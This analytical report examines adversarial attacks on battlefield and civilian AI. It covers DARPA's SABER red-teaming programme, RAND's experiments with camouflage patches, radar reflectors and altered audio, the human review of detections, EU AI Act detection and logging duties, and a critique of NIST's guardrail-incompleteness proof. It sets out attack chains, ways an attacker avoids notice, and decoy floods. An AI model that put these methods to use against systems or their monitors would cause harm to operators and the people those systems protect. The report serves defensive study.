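DARPA's earlier RED programme worked back from an attack to the tools behind it. SABER is meant to determine how much damage a well-equipped attacker could do. DARPA hypothesises that a red team can assess battlefield AI more effectively by combining physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that existing demonstrations don't establish how much damage such an attacker could do, because most took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings.

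Bastian's briefing marks eight points of attack, from the landscape where an army collects training data to the feed that carries sensor readings to the model. A red team can combine several in one chain. It might query a vehicle's model to learn how it behaves, use what it learns to design a patch, and then interfere with a second sensor that would have exposed the patch. The chain has to end in an error by the AI, so jamming a radio link merely to silence it falls outside the programme.

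SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, a ground vehicle tries to drive itself across difficult terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone relies on AI to complete its mission after electronic attack has removed human control. The programme scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its speed when not under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants R to be 40% higher in the fourth experiment than in the first.

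A red team could reach that goal without doing any more damage. If the weights are equal, an attack leaves the vehicle with 80% of its speed, and T and C are both 0.6, then R is 1.5. Halving the time and cost of the same attack raises R by 43%, to 2.14, although the vehicle is no slower.

The score also doesn't reflect whether anyone noticed the attack. An attack that the crew recognises within ten seconds counts the same as one they never suspect, if the vehicle loses the same amount of speed. DARPA could measure this with little extra effort by recording when operators first suspect an attack and what they think has changed.

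Public news since the briefing has been about contracts. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Neither announcement includes results, which is unsurprising given the schedule. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that four months of planning would precede the first exercise. If the schedule began with BAE's contract, that exercise would end around March 2027.

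Even complete results would cover only part of what soldiers now use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out language models and limits the exercises to systems that classify or detect things. But soldiers used a language model to query battlefield data at African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco, according to sources in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). Red teams would have to test such a system for hidden instructions as well as adversarial patches.

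### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

RAND, a US research organisation, had already examined how practical some of these attacks are in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable target from cameras, imaging radar and software that analyses intercepted speech. They assumed that the enemy had to alter something physical, because anyone inside the defender's network could launch more destructive attacks.

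They first tested how much an attacker needs to know. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a perfect copy of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the right architecture still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore offered little protection here, although RAND's summary says attacks are impractical partly because they require a lot of knowledge. The test favored the attacker, who could change every pixel digitally and obtain very similar training images. Similar images might be harder to obtain if an army used unusual sensors.

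Control over the scene mattered far more. Zhang and colleagues had complete knowledge of three models that detect vehicles from above, which they used to design patches. Adding the patches digitally reduced detection to almost nothing. They then printed patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove around a remote property with dense foliage and exposed high desert.

The patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances of real aerial surveillance. The enemy also can't choose the camera's angle or height.

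They add that a patch that fooled the model in 99% of frames would still fail often enough to give a moving vehicle away. At 30 frames a second, the model would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds:

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3

This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as acknowledged in a note in the study. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the correct detections all came in one stretch, ten minutes of video would contain six seconds of them and none in the rest.

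Simple metal reflectors can hide a vehicle in glare on radar. In simulations, placing one on each vehicle lowered a detection model's score on a standard measure from 57% to 32%, and retraining the model on such images raised it back to 56%. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which would draw the attention of anyone looking at the image.

The speech test compared a computed attack with cruder ways of altering a recording. The software had to identify 100 Mandarin speakers.

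| Recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82% |
| Made quieter | 75% |
| Computed (Carlini–Wagner) attack | 70% |
| Static added | 56% |
| Sampling rate reduced | 32% |

The simpler attacks worked better here. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10% did considerable damage without a listener noticing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, whose purpose was to fool transcription software. It did make software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", but it failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. It was also much harder to distinguish from a normal recording than the simpler attacks, which left clear statistical traces. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may therefore have a reason to use the more difficult method.

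Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. This seems right for a patch seen by a high-flying aircraft. It applies less clearly to SABER's ground vehicle, which may pass within metres of a patch, or to an attacker who has entered the network. Such an attacker could do something more destructive, but might prefer a small change that keeps the intrusion secret. The study also left out decoys, which make a model report things that aren't there.

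### What an absence of reported attacks can show

If attacks on battlefield models are rare, nearly every alert from a detector that checks every frame will be false. Slower forms of detection that use fewer resources can still be worthwhile, because defenders who discover an attack can retrain the model against it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing countermeasures takes days to weeks, and that a software update can reach the field in hours. They say the time needed to discover the attack varies widely and depends partly on luck.

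Suppose defenders discover each use of an attack with probability q. The attacker can expect to use it 1/q times before discovery, which is 100 times if q is 1% and ten times if q is 10%. Checking a sample of recordings by hand after each mission might achieve the 10% rate without interrupting anyone during the mission. After discovery, the attacker can still design another patch but has to pay for the work.

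It is tempting to conclude from the lack of reported attacks that there are none. How far this is justified depends on q. Suppose there are either no attacks or 20 successful ones a year, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. If there are 20, the probability that defenders report none of them is

(1 − q)²⁰

If q is 20%, this is about 1%, so a year without reports would be strong evidence that there were no attacks. If q is 1%, it is 82%, and a year without reports lowers the probability of attacks only from 50% to 45%. Armies may also keep the attacks they discover secret, which makes a lack of public reports even weaker evidence.

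RAND's case for low risk rests on experiments, which makes it stronger than an inference from the absence of reported attacks. Its researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other academics had picked their best examples. But the experiments covered only particular attacks, and an army can't use a detector it hasn't installed to find out whether the enemy has a better attack.

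### What a person in the loop can recognise

The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that attacks on military AI needn't be destabilising if people remain involved. A pattern that makes a model mistake a turtle for a rifle doesn't fool a person, who can recognise the attack and guide the system back to sensible behaviour.

In the RAND speech example, an analyst who listens to the altered recording hears a plan to retreat and can tell that the transcript is wrong, but one who reads only the transcript has no reason to doubt it. Radar images are harder to check because interpreting them takes special training. A false AIS message gives the person and the model the same wrong information.

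People also tend to see only what the model has found. In RAND's scenario, human analysts review positive detections, so they would catch a tractor that the model labeled a launcher but would never see a launcher it missed. DARPA tested a similar arrangement with four ground vehicles at Fort Knox in October 2026. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports that the operator received each detection as a cropped image. That gives the operator a good chance of stopping a shot at the wrong object, but not of noticing an enemy the vehicles missed.

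Danks limits his argument to systems that a person can follow closely. Intelligence and surveillance systems process far more data than people can read, and their output shapes what commanders believe. His extreme case is a nuclear-armed state that relies on such systems for warning. He considers requiring the AI to show its evidence, but this could limit which models can be used. A sensor that processes images on the spot may also discard the originals, and in a crisis there may be no time to look at them even if they are kept.

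Danks qualifies his claim that people will recognise attacks with "(hopefully!)", and he offers no experiment to support it. RAND tested models without analysts, and SABER's score does not include operators. Reifschneider cites a simulated camera watch in which two-thirds of operators missed a conspicuous event. That is a reason to doubt Danks's claim, but noticing an event is a different task from judging a model's answer.

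To test this directly, researchers would give operators a realistic stream of detections, alter one of them, and record whether the operators noticed, what they did and whether they suspected an attack. Each operator could provide only one natural result, because anyone who has found one attack will look for the next. Researchers would need about 90 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between recognition rates of 50% and 70%. They would need more groups to learn how earlier false alarms change the result.

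Over-reliance, in which people accept a model's answer without enough checking, can have serious consequences even without an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account doesn't attribute the mistake to an attack, but planted data would presumably have looked much the same to the analysts.

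The opposite danger is alarm fatigue, in which people stop heeding warnings because so many are false. An enemy can cause it deliberately. Zhang and colleagues note that decoys could overwhelm the analysts until the army has to ignore its AI system. Suppose analysts can check 200 detections a day and normally receive 150, of which 50 are real. If decoys add another 1,850, the analysts can check only a tenth of the total and will find about five of the 50 real targets. This tactic works even if, as Danks would expect, a person can easily recognise each decoy.

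### A warning for a three-minute decision

At African Lion, an officer told CBS News that a decision took three minutes with AI, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. A person approved the target. If checking a warning also takes three minutes, one warning doubles the decision time, and 20 warnings in an hour take up the operator's whole hour.

A usable warning therefore has to identify the doubtful output and give the evidence against it. "Possible adversarial input, score 0.83" does neither. An operator who reads "Camera detects no vehicle on the bridge; radar still tracks one" knows where to look, and the software can show the latest camera image beside the warning so that the operator can judge it directly. Danks's argument depends on operators being able to make that judgment.

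The warning should also include what is still known when the label is in doubt. RAND examined the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car, but its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. A message that an unidentified object was moving into the car's path would have been more useful than any of the labels.

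Operators need to know how far to trust a warning that the model may be under attack, preferably based on past warnings from the same equipment. For example, the record might show that of the last 50 warnings, four were attacks, 30 were sensor faults and the rest had no known cause. Operators also need a recommended action and need to know how long they have to take it. When they are deciding whether to fire at a suspected target, the safe action is usually to wait. But waiting may be the most dangerous choice for a crew defending itself against an incoming drone, so the warning should direct them to another sensor at once.

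Operators can usually leave the attacker's identity until later, and a hasty guess could do harm. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a project for the British Foreign Office, examined five scenarios and found that malfunctions are hard to distinguish from deliberate attacks. The researchers think this ambiguity and the difficulty of attributing attacks could lead to miscalculation. Specialists can look for the cause in the recordings once the operator has dealt with the danger.

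## The EU AI Act's duty to detect attacks

Starting in December 2027, Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act will require attack detection for civilian systems whose failure could seriously harm people. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its separate rules on logs, monitoring and incident reports affect how much of what a provider detects reaches the people who run the system.

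### What Article 15(5) requires

The duty covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are part of products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used in areas the Act lists, including critical infrastructure and law enforcement. *Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires these systems' technical defences to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

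The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. A hospital that uses the system is a deployer and has other duties. But the people who need to act on an alarm usually work for the deployer, and Article 15(5) doesn't require alarms to reach them. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested. A hospital could look there for a detector's false-positive rate, and ask the provider for it if it is missing.

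*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act doesn't expect complex models to resist every attack. The appropriate level of protection depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the Act gives little indication of what might be appropriate.

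The state of the art sets a modest standard for detecting attacks. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* caught fewer than half of the attacks it was trained on while flagging 5% of harmless images. A provider could reasonably argue that such a detector would raise too many false alarms in a hospital, but would find it harder to justify leaving out a simple comparison between two sensors. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act regulates whole systems, so measures outside the model also count toward compliance.

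Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors. They need only be "resilient" against attacks, which Nolte and colleagues read as a slightly lower standard because providers have less control over attackers. The legal standard therefore depends on whether somebody caused the error deliberately, and this may not be known for a long time. The difference also gives a provider accused of selling a fragile system some reason to blame an attacker.

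### Dates and draft standards

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as medical devices. These dates apply even if the technical standards are late. The duties themselves have not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

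The duty applies to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A private clinic that buys a diagnostic model in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without the duty applying. This exemption also gives providers a reason not to change an old design, even when it needs better defences.

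The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards, which the European Commission originally wanted by April 2025. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers who follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the law. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that a standard on quality management reached this stage in October 2026.

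The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. That would leave less than 11 months for the Commission's review and for providers to adapt before the first deadline. To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote on an AI standard after a positive consultation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then address comments only in the next version, so the first could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

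The draft defines detection as a measure intended to identify attacks, including attempted ones. A certified model that withstands attacks without anyone noticing them would not meet this definition. If a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify it in the technical documentation.

The draft also promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. For a detector, these criteria would need to include a false-positive rate suited to the expected base rate of attacks and a test against an adaptive attacker.

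### A hidden lorry in a road tunnel

Suppose that in 2029 a lorry breaks down in a road tunnel. A camera model, sold the year before, is supposed to spot stopped vehicles and close the lane, but it reports nothing. A car hits the lorry and its driver is badly hurt. Somebody then notices an odd pattern printed on the lorry's rear doors. The model would probably count as high-risk under the Act, because it is used in managing road traffic to protect people.

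The tunnel operator's staff see the crash first and have the video. The provider has the model and perhaps its confidence values, and the police have the lorry. Investigators would need evidence from all three to test whether the pattern hid the lorry.

Under Article 26, the operator must immediately inform the provider and then the national authority that supervises such products. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authority once it finds a link between its system and the injury, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

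Nobody has to establish that an attack caused the crash. A patch, dirt on the lens and poor training would all lead to the same report. This is sensible because it can take a long time to tell an attack from a fault, but an authority could receive 20 reports of missed vehicles without learning that anyone suspected a patch.

The question does come up under the NIS 2 Directive, a separate EU law on cybersecurity that covers many hospitals and transport operators. If the crash counts as a significant incident under that law, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours and say whether it suspects a malicious act, without needing proof. Neither law requires the operator to find out who printed the pattern or why.

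If the staff had spotted the lorry in time, there would have been no serious incident to report. The operator would still have to inform the provider and the authority, and suspend use of the system, if it had reason to think the system presented a risk. The duty to suspend could discourage an operator from reporting a vague suspicion, since its staff would then have to watch every screen themselves.

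When an AI medical device harms a patient's health, the manufacturer reports it under the rules for medical devices. For these devices, the AI Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

### What the logs would show

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18229-1*, planned for publication in May 2027, gives the details. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur. In the tunnel, that could be a missing report from the camera model when a road sensor registers a stopped vehicle.

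The draft's concept of traceability is less suited to revealing attacks. The logs should allow the provider or an authority to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both would be true during a patch attack, because the attacker changes what is in front of the camera without altering the software. The logs could therefore show no fault even though the system failed to detect the lorry.

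Investigators would need the input itself. The Act expressly requires stored inputs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and only for searches that led to a match. Someone who wears a pattern that prevents a match would leave no picture in the required record.

Six months may also be too short, because a missed tumour might not come to light until a scan a year later. Where harm is irreversible, the draft would require the provider to ensure that logs are kept until the harm can be identified and attributed.

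Keeping every input for that long would be expensive. A high-definition camera produces frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At three bytes per pixel and 25 frames a second, the exact images come to

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 25 ≈ 156 million bytes per second

or about 13 terabytes a day. Six months of this would fill some 2,500 terabytes for one camera, whereas compressed video at four megabits a second would need about eight. A printed pattern would probably survive compression, but a faint perturbation might not. A cheaper arrangement is to hold the last ten minutes of exact frames, about 93 gigabytes, and save them whenever there is an accident or two sensors disagree. This would still lose any attack that nobody suspected within ten minutes.

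### NIST's proof

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI defences instead of relying on a fixed set. It concerns guardrails, the filters and rules that block forbidden requests to a language model, such as those for bomb-making instructions. NIST's Apostol Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt.

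Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. He treats guardrails as programs that check proofs. In the main version, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. The set of blocked prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless words. The argument goes as follows:

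1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker can verify a proof of this statement for some blocked prompt. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a pair, and then outputs the prompt.
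3. The search program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits c for everything else.
4. When n is large, c + log₂ n is less than n. A program shorter than n bits has then output x, which contradicts the proof it found.

So for large n, the checker can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt, although it is true of infinitely many. Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

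The proof doesn't show that every filter has a gap. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. In the proof, x is already one of the prompts that the policy blocks. The proof also applies unchanged to a filter that rejects everything, and such a filter lets no attack through.

A filter that rejects everything is useless. The practical difficulty is blocking harmful prompts while accepting harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't address that trade-off.

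Vassilev's version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, has another problem when the guardrail is much larger than the longest prompt. For any prompt, a program only slightly longer than the prompt can output it, so n can't be much larger than the longest prompt. But n must also be larger than the search program, which contains the guardrail. A prompt of a million tokens, at four 8-bit characters per token, takes about 32 million bits, while a guardrail with 100 million 16-bit parameters takes 1.6 billion. No value of n meets both conditions here, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

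NIST recommends constantly searching for new harmful prompts, regularly updating guardrails, and planning how to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, because adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated published detectors. Recovering quickly also requires somebody to notice the attack. The AI Act similarly requires providers to keep reviewing risks and to collect data on how their systems perform in use.

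### Sharing incidents, and reasons not to

Vassilev told NIST that after hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits the same weakness in another system. A tunnel operator who discovers a patch could therefore help others by reporting it. Under the Act, a provider that finds its system doesn't comply must inform the operators who use it, but operators who use a different provider's system may not be told.

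Voluntary channels also exist for sharing information about attacks. MITRE, the research organisation behind *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In 2024 it began accepting confidential reports of AI incidents and sharing anonymised data among contributors. The public AI Incident Database draws largely on press reports, so it will miss most attacks that the press doesn't cover. The joint US advisory recommends that companies exchange data on anyone they suspect of extraction.

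Privacy makes it especially hard for hospitals to share evidence of an attack, because the evidence may be a patient's scan. A hospital would normally remove the patient's name and other identifying marks first. If the software does this by covering all text in the image, it may also cover the attacker's hidden instruction. The hospital could copy the instruction into the report before covering the text, but a faint perturbation is harder to separate from the scan.

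A report can also be evidence against whoever files it, because it records that a system failed. An injured person might use it in court. Providers that breach their high-risk duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Anonymising the report offers only limited protection, because anyone who read about the tunnel crash could recognise it.

There are also good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret. Anyone with a printer could reuse a published patch, and a detailed account of how the operator detected it would help the next attacker avoid detection. Sharing the details through a restricted channel reduces this risk but reaches fewer operators. Widely circulating a warning that vehicles with a certain kind of pattern may go undetected would be safer than circulating the pattern itself, and control-room staff would still know what to look for.
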